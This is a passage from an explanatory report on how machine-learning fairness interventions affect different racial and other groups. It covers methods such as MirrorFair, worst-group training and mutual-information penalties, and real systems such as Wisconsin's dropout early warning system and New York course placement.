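Standard fairness measures nevertheless rated the variant worse. Its gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, and its equal opportunity gap was larger in seven and smaller in two. An invented example shows why:

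| | Privileged | Unprivileged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| MirrorFair | 77% | 56% | 21 points |
| MirrorFairU | 80% | 56% | 24 points |

Unprivileged people do equally well under both methods, and privileged people do better under the variant. Ordinary MirrorFair still scores better on a measure based on the gap, because the privileged group's 3-point loss narrows the gap. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. In this example, moving to the variant from either no intervention or ordinary MirrorFair is a Pareto improvement in the two groups' selection rates.

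A gap may matter in itself when people compete for the same jobs, because an advantage for one group reduces another's chances even if the second group's selection rate stays the same. This concern is much weaker for something like a medical check or a tutoring offer, which benefits a person regardless of how many others receive it.

The variant raised the overall selection rate by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair, so a college with a fixed number of places could not use it in this form. Precision, which reflects how often a model's predictions of each outcome are correct, was also worse in six tasks and better in none. Some of the extra favourable predictions were therefore wrong, which could matter to a lender or a court.

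The variant can still lower a group's selection rate. Ordinary MirrorFair did so for the unprivileged group in two of the 32 tasks, and the variant treats that group the same way. With four groups, the researchers applied MirrorFair only to the two least favoured ones. Ordinary MirrorFair had lowered the third group's selection rate in two of the 12 tasks, and the variant did no better for that group. The researchers also chose which groups to leave alone after seeing how MirrorFair affected them in the same tasks, so the results may look better than they would on new data.

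The same weakness would apply to pooled racial groups. A developer would have to check each group in the unprivileged pool and keep the original predictions for any group the intervention harms.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more aggressive approach that left the privileged group's predictions alone and lowered the unprivileged group's cutoff until both groups had the same selection rate. Compared with MirrorFair, this produced a higher selection rate for the unprivileged group in 24 tasks, but lower accuracy in 24 and a larger equal opportunity gap in 21. Closing the whole gap in selection rates without taking anything from the privileged group therefore tends to produce a lot more mistakes.

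### Stroke prediction: interventions that widen the gap

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, found that interventions often fail to narrow the gap they target, although they usually did so in the experiments so far. Their toolkit lets developers test 12 interventions, alone or in combination, on seven types of model.

They first created artificial datasets, each with a fault that a particular intervention should correct. For example, one had very few people from some groups, and another had wrong labels for borderline cases. Single interventions reduced the equalized odds gap by an average of 1.8 points, and combinations reduced it by 3.3.

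They then predicted strokes among 11,160 US patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and compared groups defined by race (Black or White) and sex. Here the results were far worse:

| | Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single interventions | 22.3% | +7.2 points |
| Combinations | 26.2% | +16.3 points |

Combining interventions narrowed the gap slightly more often, but made it much wider on average. Some combinations worked well. For example, reweighting with an ensemble of models trained on balanced samples reduced a random forest's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, with only a small loss of predictive performance. The random forest already had the smallest gap of the seven models, so choosing it would have narrowed the gap more than most of the interventions did.

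The results were probably poor partly because the test was more demanding. Chen and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, trained and tested their models on random parts of the same data. Souligne and colleagues trained on patients from six states and tested on patients from five other states in later years. Black patients made up 9% of the training group and 28% of the test group, and the proportion of patients who had a stroke rose from 7% to 15%. An intervention tuned to the first population may have corrected for differences that had changed in the second. This would resemble the proposed explanation for levelling down, in which fairness on the training data also fails to carry over to new data. Souligne and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but a hospital or college that uses a model on a new population faces the same risk.

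Small subgroups may also have contributed. Before any intervention, the decision tree had an equalized odds gap of 100 points, meaning that a rate was 0% in one subgroup and 100% in another. Gaps this extreme often come from rates based on very few people. But noise alone should narrow the gap about as often as it widens it, so it would not easily explain average increases of 7 and 16 points.

Souligne and colleagues report gaps and overall performance, but not each subgroup's rates. Their results are good evidence that interventions can fail, but they don't show which subgroups ended up worse off.

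### Side effects in language models

Correcting a model's bias on one attribute can change how it treats people who differ in another. Researchers call this bias spillover. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested for it in three small language models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each model to avoid gender stereotypes, then checked its answers about eight other attributes, including race, age, religion and physical appearance.

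The questions came from BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a bad teacher. The ambiguous version gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "not answerable". Another version adds that the female teacher had many negative reviews, so the right answer is the female teacher.

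The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization. This method takes pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, compared with the original model. They made 7,694 pairs from questions about gender.

After training, total accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The results for physical appearance show what the totals hid, in percentage points:

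| | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the total is close to the average of the two columns. Paraschou and colleagues compare this result to Simpson's paradox, but it is simpler than the Berkeley admissions case, because one part improved, the other got worse, and the larger change determined the sign of the total.

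In Llama, accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. For race and ethnicity, accuracy rose in all three models, by 1.5 to 11.6 points, so training on one attribute can raise or lower accuracy on another.

The drop for physical appearance does not necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced. They may have become more likely to give a definite answer, which would help when a question contains enough information and hurt when it doesn't. A model gets an ambiguous question wrong by naming a person without evidence, and accuracy doesn't show whether that person is the one a stereotype would suggest. Counting how often the wrong answers matched the stereotype would help separate these explanations. The researchers also note that they trained and tested on questions in a similar format, which makes it hard to tell how much the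 models learned about fairness and how much about the format.

Paraschou and colleagues cite two other studies that found spillover. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) targeted gender and race. Improving fairness on the intended attribute sometimes worsened it on others and made the models' language less coherent. For ordinary prediction models, a 2024 study by Zhenpeng Chen and others found that correcting for one attribute reduced fairness on another in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% in the worst case.

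These effects are between attributes, such as gender and physical appearance, not between racial groups. BBQ's score for race and ethnicity combines results for all groups, so it could improve even if answers about one group got worse. The three models date from December 2023 to September 2024 and are much less capable than current ones, in which the effects could be larger, smaller or absent.

### A case where two groups seem to fare alike

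In a study of criminal justice, an intervention appears to have affected Black and Hispanic people in much the same way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They compared Black people with everyone else and, separately, Hispanic people with everyone else, without pooling the two groups.

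Both groups started at a disadvantage, but it was larger for Black people. After accounting for factors such as criminal history, the researchers estimated that risk scores were 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for the rest of the population, and 5% to 9% higher for Hispanic people. A single correction for both groups could therefore be too small for Black people or too large for Hispanic people.

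They then trained many models with different degrees of adjustment towards statistical parity, and compared the most accurate model with one that had almost equal selection rates. They counted mistakes using records of who was arrested again within two years. One kind of mistake fell from 63 to 2 for Black people and from 67 to 7 for Hispanic people, while the other kind rose from 107 to 250 for Black people and from 126 to 251 for Hispanic people. Using equalized odds instead of statistical parity produced similar results.

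Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the extra mistakes should not automatically count against the fairness intervention. Arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so a model that predicts arrests less accurately could still predict better who commits crimes. This is a reasonable objection to making accuracy on arrests the goal, but arrest data alone cannot show that the adjusted model is better.

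The similarity between the results for Black and Hispanic people is much less convincing. In the comparison by race, the original model made 90 mistakes of the first kind, 63 for Black people and 27 for everyone else. In the Hispanic comparison it also made 90, of which 67 were for Hispanic people. If nobody belonged to both groups, together they would account for 130 of the 90 mistakes, which is impossible, so either the groups overlap or the counts contain an error. If many people are in both groups, the results would look alike even if the intervention affected Black and Hispanic people differently.

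It is also unclear which type of error fell. The researchers define a false negative as someone wrongly classified as low risk, and report that false negatives almost disappeared. But they conclude that low-risk people are now very unlikely to be classified as high risk, which would follow from a fall in false positives.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that disadvantaged groups can gain together. The selection rates of the two least favoured of their four groups both rose much more often than they fell. Opposite effects on disadvantaged groups are therefore worth checking for, but they are not a general rule. The COMPAS data are public, so it would be fairly easy to repeat the criminal justice analysis with each person in exactly one racial category and see whether Black and Hispanic defendants still fare alike.

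## Methods built for more than two groups

Once each person belongs to exactly one racial category, a developer can give a fairness method a separate target for each group. Separate targets remove pooling as one reason a method might help Hispanic students and hurt Black students, but trade-offs can remain. Wang and colleagues compared Black and White patients without pooling, and some of their interventions still lowered false alarms for one group while raising them for the other.

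### One constraint for each group

Exponentiated gradient reduction can take five racial groups instead of two pools. For statistical parity, each group a then has a pair of constraints, where ε is the tolerance:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1) ≤ ε

Pr(Ŷ = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ ε

Two pooled groups need four constraints, and five racial groups need ten. Equalized odds doubles these numbers because it covers both true and false positive rates. Each constraint has its own weight in training, so training can lower the cutoff more for Black students than for Hispanic students if Black students are further behind.

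This invented example has four groups of equal size and a fixed number of favourable predictions. It shows one way to equalise selection rates between two pools and the only way to equalise them across all four groups.

| | Before | Two pools equal | Four groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Asian | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Black | 50% | 60% | 75% |

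With two pools, Black and Hispanic students each gain 10 points and stay 30 points apart. With four groups, the gaps disappear, but Hispanic students lose 5 points because they started above the overall rate. A group can therefore gain when a developer pools it with another group and lose when it has its own constraint. If the number of favourable predictions were not fixed, giving every group a rate of 50% would also satisfy the constraints, but that would be levelling down.

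*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* extends the method to more than two outcomes and can enforce statistical parity and equalized odds together. Its constraints cover any number of groups, but its experiments compare only two at a time. The next table shows the results for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, with men and women as the two groups.

| Constraint | Gap in selection rates | Gap in equal opportunity | Accuracy |
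|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 points | 14.0 points | 83.6% |
| Statistical parity | 1.8 points | 26.9 points | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 82.2% |
| Both | 7.7 points | 11.9 points | 82.9% |

The first two constraints come from the original method, and only the last row is new. Enforcing statistical parity alone nearly doubled the gap in equal opportunity. The new version narrowed both gaps, but it narrowed each one less than the constraint designed for that gap did.

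With more than two outcomes, the effect on accuracy varied a lot. When the models sorted US communities into bands of violent crime, the statistical parity version cut the racial gap from 38 points to 19, but accuracy fell from 47% to 34%. When they sorted law school applicants into bands by admission score, the gap between men and women fell from 8 points to 2 and accuracy rose slightly.

The paper reports only absolute gaps and overall performance, so readers can't tell whether the unprivileged group gained, the privileged group lost, or the gap changed direction. It leaves combinations such as race and sex to future work. The experiments show that the method can narrow gaps between two groups, but they don't test whether separate constraints would have helped Black and Hispanic students equally.

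### A game between a learner and an auditor

Writing out every constraint is easy for five racial groups but impractical for millions of combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues, who named the problem of fairness gerrymandering, avoid this by adding constraints only as they become relevant. They set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. For false positive rates, the simpler version works as follows:

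1. The Learner trains a model with no fairness penalty.
2. The Auditor takes the average of all the Learner's models so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, weighted by the subgroup's size. If the violation exceeds the tolerance γ, the Auditor puts a penalty of size C on that subgroup.
3. The Learner averages the Auditor's penalties over all the rounds so far, converts them into a cost for each possible mistake, and trains a new model that minimises the total cost.
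4. They repeat the last two steps many times. The final predictor picks one of the Learner's models at random for each prediction.

Suppose the models predict which communities have high violent crime, and a subgroup with 10% of all communities gets too many false alarms. A false alarm normally costs 1. If the whole penalty falls on this subgroup, and s is the subgroup's share of the low-crime communities, the cost becomes:

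- 1 + C × (1 − s) for a community in the subgroup;
- 1 − C × s for any other community.

When C = 10, as in the experiments, and s = 0.1, the penalty for a false alarm is 10 inside the subgroup and 0 outside it. The Learner can therefore close the gap by reducing false alarms in the subgroup, adding them elsewhere, or both. Averaging over many rounds usually makes the penalties less extreme but doesn't change the direction of the incentive.

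A more complicated version of the game provably gets close to the most accurate fair model in a reasonable number of rounds if both players can solve their own problems perfectly, which is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used the simpler version in their experiments, with both players using linear regression. On the income data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, although it produced some useful models along the way.

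The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset:

- For crime in US communities, the worst violation fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a weight of 10%, that means cutting a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points.
- For student course grades, the violation fell to zero with only a 2% increase in error. Constraining one attribute at a time never got below 0.002, even with an increase of more than 3%.
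- For bar exam results, each further reduction in unfairness cost about the same amount of accuracy.
- For income, some reductions were cheap and others expensive.

These losses are fairly small for protecting so many subgroups, though they were measured on the training data and could be larger for new people. Weighting by group size still allows large differences for small groups.

Kearns and colleagues also tracked how the treatment of subgroups changed during training. They used only two attributes from the crime data, the percentages of Black and white residents, so that they could check 400 subgroups directly. At first, mostly white communities had too many false alarms. By the seventh round, mostly Black communities had too many, and by the thirteenth the pattern had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds the largest violation was below 0.0028. A developer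 who stopped training early could therefore end up with a model that shifts the disadvantage to the other group.

Most of the published results show only the worst violation, and the check of 400 subgroups shows how far each was from the overall rate. Neither gives the subgroups' own false positive rates before and after the intervention. Levelling down is possible, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone satisfies every constraint. Kearns and colleagues rely on such a model to guarantee that at least one fair solution exists. The Learner is penalized for the many mistakes this model makes, but the constraints do not rule out milder levelling down.

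### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach drops the goal of equal rates and tries to make the worst-off group's predictions as good as possible. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on be the average losses for each group, where the loss is higher when a model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The aim is to find the model that minimises the largest of them:

minimise max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₖ)

One training method gives each group a weight and alternates between two steps:

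1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(r × ℓ), where ℓ is the group's loss and r is the step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.4. With r = 1, the worse-off group's weight rises to 55% after one round. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 73% after five rounds.

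Levelling down brings no benefit here, because making a better-off group worse off cannot reduce the largest loss. But the objective also lets better-off groups' losses rise without penalty until they match the worst-off group's.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested five versions of this method on hospital records. They also tried simpler changes, such as training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in the training data, and choosing the model settings that worked best for the worst-off group. The models predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days.

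With few exceptions, a single model trained on everyone in the usual way did at least as well for every group as these approaches did. The simpler changes tended to work better than worst-group training.

The largest dataset came from Stanford and covered 212,140 patients, whom the researchers divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and other. They used AUC to measure how well the models ranked patients by risk. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.80 for White patients and between 0.82 and 0.84 for the other groups, so the models were least accurate at ranking White patients, whom most studies would call privileged.

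The model's estimates of the risk of death were off by an average of 0.65 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 0.27 for all patients. Balancing the training data reduced the error for Black patients by about 0.35 points. None of the worst-group methods clearly improved these estimates for any racial group.

Ranking groups by loss picks out yet another kind of worst-off group, because loss is usually higher where the outcome is more common. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. Predicting each age group's death rate for everyone in it would give a loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Worst-group training would then concentrate on older patients even if the model treated both groups equally well.

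This may partly explain the results when the researchers grouped patients by age. Worst-group training made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. Predictions worsened least when the training adjusted each group's loss for its death rate. But they worsened most when it used AUC to choose the worst-off group, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

A more basic limit is that giving a group extra weight adds no new information about it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting data on more patients from the group, or finding predictors that make its outcomes easier to predict. Jeong and colleagues' results with school data are consistent with this limit, since changing the racial mix of the training data mostly moved the cutoff.

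Reweighting might do more for simple models or small datasets, which the study mostly did not cover. The study could also have missed modest gains for small groups. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, about 160 of whom died, so a test set with a quarter of the patients would contain only about 40 of those deaths. In the other two databases, the researchers put Asian and Hispanic patients in a single category with others, so readers cannot tell from those results whether the two groups fared differently.

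Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one reports the change for every group it defines, so readers can see that the methods mostly failed to help instead of guessing from a gap between groups. But the results cover ranking, risk estimates and loss, not error rates at a cutoff, so they don't show how many more patients in each group a hospital would wrongly flag or miss.

### Penalising any link between group and prediction

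Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, replace the list of constraints with a single penalty. Training minimises:

loss + η × I(A; Ŷ)

The developer chooses η, which sets how much fairness counts. I(A; Ŷ) is the mutual information between group and prediction, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σₐ Pr(a) × Σ_ŷ Pr(ŷ | a) × log [Pr(ŷ | a) / Pr(ŷ)]

It is zero when every group has the same selection rate, so it measures departures from statistical parity. For equal opportunity, the same calculation uses only people who actually succeed.

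The penalty can detect fairness gerrymandering if the developer defines groups by combinations of attributes. In the earlier example, where a model selects only Black men and white women, the mutual information is zero for race alone and for sex alone. It is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) for race and sex together, which is the highest possible value for a yes-or-no prediction.

Small groups still count for little, because the formula multiplies each group's term by its share of the population. If a model selects half the population but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of it, that group adds about 0.007 to the total. A group with 40% of the population would add the same amount if its selection rate differed from the overall rate by 9 percentage points.

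The main result comes from a model that classified hair colour in photos of faces. At the strongest setting, the mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy fell by 9.1%, the largest accuracy loss in that test. The four groups were based on sex and whether the photo was labelled "chubby", so the result is evidence that the method can handle several groups and outcomes, but not that it works for racial groups.

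A test on income data is more relevant, although it divided race only into White and non-White. Combining race with sex and relationship status made eight groups. With a strong enough penalty, the selection rates of all eight were within 20 points of each other. Monnier and colleagues treat this as acceptable, but a college might not, since the gap between men and women in the income example above is smaller than that. The method worked less well for equal opportunity, particularly for non-White groups, because the data contained few high earners from which to estimate their rates.

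Monnier and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one, using 20 groups defined by race and sex. At the strongest setting they report, the average distance between a group's selection rate and the overall rate fell from 5.5 points to about 1, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. About three quarters of the people had low incomes, so a model that always predicted a low income would be about 75% accurate. The selection rates may therefore have converged partly because the model predicted high incomes less often for everyone. The paper reports combined scores and gaps between pairs of groups, but not each group's rate, so readers cannot rule out levelling down.

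### Allocating resources instead of changing predictions

All the methods so far change a model's predictions. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) instead uses a model to decide where to spend money or effort to change people's actual outcomes. The model estimates how each group would respond to each option. It uses race and gender only to divide people into groups, so it doesn't have to treat them as causes of the outcome, an assumption researchers disagree about.

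Let Rₖ(z) be group k's expected rate of some good outcome if an organisation chooses option z. One objective is to minimise the sum of the gaps between every pair of groups:

minimise Σ |Rⱼ(z) − Rₖ(z)|

The organisation can add a budget limit and a "do no harm" rule that prevents any group's expected rate from falling. Chen and colleagues' variant of MirrorFair had a similar aim, since it left the privileged group's predictions unchanged.

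Bynum and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented employer that wants more applications from the gender that applies less often. It can afford a booth at one of two universities' career fairs. Students from either university can attend both fairs, so each booth affects applications from both places. University 1 has 100 students in group A and 150 in group B, and University 2 has 75 and 100. Their figures give the following application rates:

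| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No booth | 7.9% | 16.0% | 8.1 points |
| Booth at University 1 | 15.7% | 24.0% | 8.3 points |
| Booth at University 2 | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.0 points |

The framework picks University 2 because a booth there leaves the smallest gap. But both groups would apply more often with the booth at University 1. Choosing University 2 gives up about nine applications, including one or two from group A, the group the employer wanted to help. The "do no harm" rule would not change the choice, because both groups do better with a booth at either university than with none.

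Bynum and colleagues also offer an objective that avoids this result. The organisation sets a minimum rate κ and minimises the total amount by which groups fall short of it:

minimise Σ max(κ − Rₖ(z), 0)

If the minimum is 20%, group A falls 4.3 points short with a booth at University 1 and 5 points short with a booth at University 2. Group B is above the minimum in both cases, so the employer would choose University 1. A developer could apply the same idea to predictions by setting a minimum true positive rate for every racial group, so that lowering another group's rate would never count as progress.

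## Systems in use: what a changed prediction does to students

A minimum true positive rate for every group helps students only if a prediction of success is good for them. Such a prediction usually helps a college applicant, but it can mean that a student who might need tutoring isn't offered any.

### One mistake in two uses

If a model wrongly predicts that a student won't finish college, an admissions office that relies on the prediction will turn her away. The office will probably never discover its mistake, because she doesn't get the chance to show that she could have finished.

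If an advising office relies on the same prediction, a student wrongly predicted not to finish may get a call from an adviser or free tutoring. She would have finished anyway, so the college wastes a little money. But the adviser could also harm her. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), a press release about the study by Gándara and colleagues, mentions a concern that predictions could steer Black and Hispanic students towards courses or majors that seem easier. Gándara adds that staff who offer extra support must be careful not to treat these students as less likely to succeed.

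The opposite mistake, predicting success for a student who will fail, gets an applicant admitted but leaves an enrolled student without help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, choose a fairness measure according to the use. When a programme provides help, the main concern should be missing people who need it. When a decision is punitive, such as denying bail, the main concern should be singling people out wrongly. By this reasoning, an admissions office would look first at equal opportunity, and an advising office at predictive equality, because the advising office's false positives are the students who miss out on help.

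The same intervention can therefore help Black students in admissions and hurt them in advising. Suppose it gave Black students the error rates that Gándara and colleagues found for White students, which would satisfy equalized odds between the two groups. Out of 100 Black students, the model would predict success for about 18 more, of whom four would finish and 14 would not. In admissions, that could mean 18 more offers. In advising, it would mean 18 fewer students flagged for help, including the 14 who would not finish. This is levelling down in advising, because the gap closes only when the model misses struggling Black students as often as struggling White ones.

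### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the best-documented system in use. From 2012 to 2023, it estimated how likely each public middle school student was to graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with more than 40 inputs, including race, test scores, attendance and disciplinary record. Counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

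The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how DEWS labeled students using a score, their estimated chance of graduating. A student was high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5%, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5%, and moderate risk otherwise. The margin was about 3 points for nearly all students, so a student with a score of 75% was labeled "high risk". About 11% of students received that label each year.

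In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union after racist incidents describe how the labels hurt them. The article reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

The first figure can only refer to warnings, because most of the system's predictions were right. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time. Slightly under 70% of high-risk students also graduated, so most warnings were false alarms. A system that warns about students with a 75% chance of graduating will inevitably produce many false alarms.

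The racial comparison is harder to interpret, because Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. The scores were too low for both groups, but more so for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would therefore reach White students before non-White students at equal risk.

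Both findings can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. This invented example uses 1,000 students from each group, with graduation rates close to Wisconsin's:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 940 | 750 |
| Students labelled high risk | 60 | 350 |
| Labelled students who graduate | 48 | 210 |
| Share of warnings that were wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who received a warning | 5% | 28% |

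A warning about a White student is more likely to be wrong, yet a Black student who will graduate is more than five times as likely to receive one as a White student who will graduate. This second disparity is in the false negative rate, shown in the last row. An intervention that lowered that rate for Black students would spare some of them an undeserved label, but it would probably also remove warnings from Black students who needed help and were already behind White students in the queue. Which effect matters more depends on what the label did to students.

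### What the label did

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just below the high-risk threshold with students just above it. These students were nearly identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the threshold is probably an effect of the label and whatever help or stigma came with it. The researchers included only districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

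| Change in label | Students | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate, all students | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high, all students | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high, non-White students | 1,086 | +1.8 points | −7.0 to 10.7 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be impressive for a label, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect, and the estimate falls to 2.4 points when the researchers include students twice as far from the threshold. We can also learn little from these estimates about students with much lower scores, who may have needed help most.

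The estimate for non-White students pools Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial students, so it could hide a benefit for one group and harm to another. Its interval is also too wide to show whether non-White students as a whole gained less than White students.

When a warning leads to help that works, the student graduates and the warning looks like a false alarm. These results show that this can explain only a few of the false alarms in Wisconsin. If the label raised graduation by 5 points, about five of the roughly 70 graduates among every 100 high-risk students graduated because of it, and the others would have graduated anyway.

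One likely reason for the uncertain effect is that a label alone gives students no help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them, so we can't tell whether the help failed or students never received it.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that Wisconsin could have done as well without individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated and 68% of the second's, so many students in both groups could have benefited from help. Five high schools, where more than two thirds of students were Black or Hispanic, accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending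 money to those schools would avoid labelling anyone, but it could overlook struggling students in successful districts.

The label also raises a legal problem. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, explains that a US government body can treat people differently by race only if the treatment serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored. Preventing dropouts seems to be such an interest, but the defence is much weaker if the system doesn't prevent them. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told her that stigma without a demonstrable benefit could be a civil rights violation.

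In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students. It withdrew the data on 12 October and advised schools to rely on local information. In August 2026, its web page still carried a notice that the department was evaluating the systems' future.

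### Community colleges in Virginia

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found a similar conflict between measures in Virginia's community colleges. They built one model to predict whether students would earn at least a C in a course and another to predict whether they would earn a degree or certificate within six years. They compared only Black and White students.

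The course model identified about 60% of the Black students who did not succeed and 52% of the White students who did not. But Black students were less likely to pass than White students with the same score, so the higher rate does not mean that they would get more than their share of support. Among the 30% of students with the lowest scores, 47% of Black students passed, compared with 54% of White students. If colleges had offered help to this 30%, some White students would have received it ahead of Black students at greater risk.

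To measure the problem, Bird and colleagues took the list of students who would get help and replaced White students on it with Black students just above the cutoff, until both groups on the list had the same success rate. If colleges helped the lowest-scoring tenth of students, these replacements would raise the share of all Black students who get help from 14.1% to 17.3%.

This method can overstate the bias. A group with more students at the very bottom will have a lower average success rate on the list even if every score is accurate. The result for the course model is still convincing, because Black students also did worse than White students who had nearly identical scores. The result for the degree model is less clear, because both groups' scores matched outcomes fairly well at the lower end and far more than a tenth of Black students were in the lowest tenth.

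The effect of correcting a model also depends on how its scores are used. At the upper end of the degree model's scores, Black students again did worse than White students with the same score. If a college used those scores to pick students for an honours programme, the bias would help Black students, and correcting it would give them fewer places. Correcting the course model, by contrast, would give them more tutoring.

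Adding race as a predictor reduced the bias in the course model with almost no change in accuracy, but slightly increased it in the degree model. Training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students didn't remove the bias from either model. The bias was more than twice as large for new students as for returning ones, and Black students were more likely to be new. Colleges may therefore need better information about students when they arrive.

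### Course placement in New York

The Virginia models show what colleges might do with a prediction, while *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) tests what happens when they act on one. Many US colleges use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level mathematics and English or must first take remedial courses, which cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. At seven community colleges in New York, the researchers randomly assigned 12,526 students to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm that also used information such as high school grades.

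The algorithm placed 6.6 percentage points more students in college-level mathematics and 32 points more in college-level English. Pass rates stayed about the same, as the colleges had expected when they chose the cutoffs. Students earned an average of 0.56 more college credits in their first term.

Placement in college-level courses rose for Black, Hispanic and White students, but by different amounts. Black students gained more than White students in English, while Hispanic students gained less than White students in mathematics. If the researchers had pooled Black and Hispanic students, they could have missed this difference. Pass rates were similar across the groups. The increase in college credits was not statistically significant for any single racial group, so the evidence that each group benefited is stronger for placement than for later achievement.

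At one college, nearly every student qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two systems. This let the researchers estimate how often each system placed students who were equally likely to pass. The table gives the shortfall compared with White students, in percentage points:

| | Placement test | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Black students, mathematics | 15 | 6 to 7 |
| Hispanic students, mathematics | 14 | 1 to 2 |
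| Black students, English | 21 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic students, English | 13 | 0 |

Remedial courses are meant to help students whom a college expects to fail. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only 10% of students would earn more credits by starting in remedial mathematics, and only 6% by starting in remedial English. The extra teaching that followed a prediction of failure left most students worse off.

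### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues tested a fairness intervention on four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects. They ranked everyone by predicted need, then set a separate cutoff for each group so that each programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. The total number selected stayed the same.

| Programme | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
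|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | White and non-White people; also White, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing inspections, San José, California | Serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students who are old for their grade and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Requests that miss their funding goal | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

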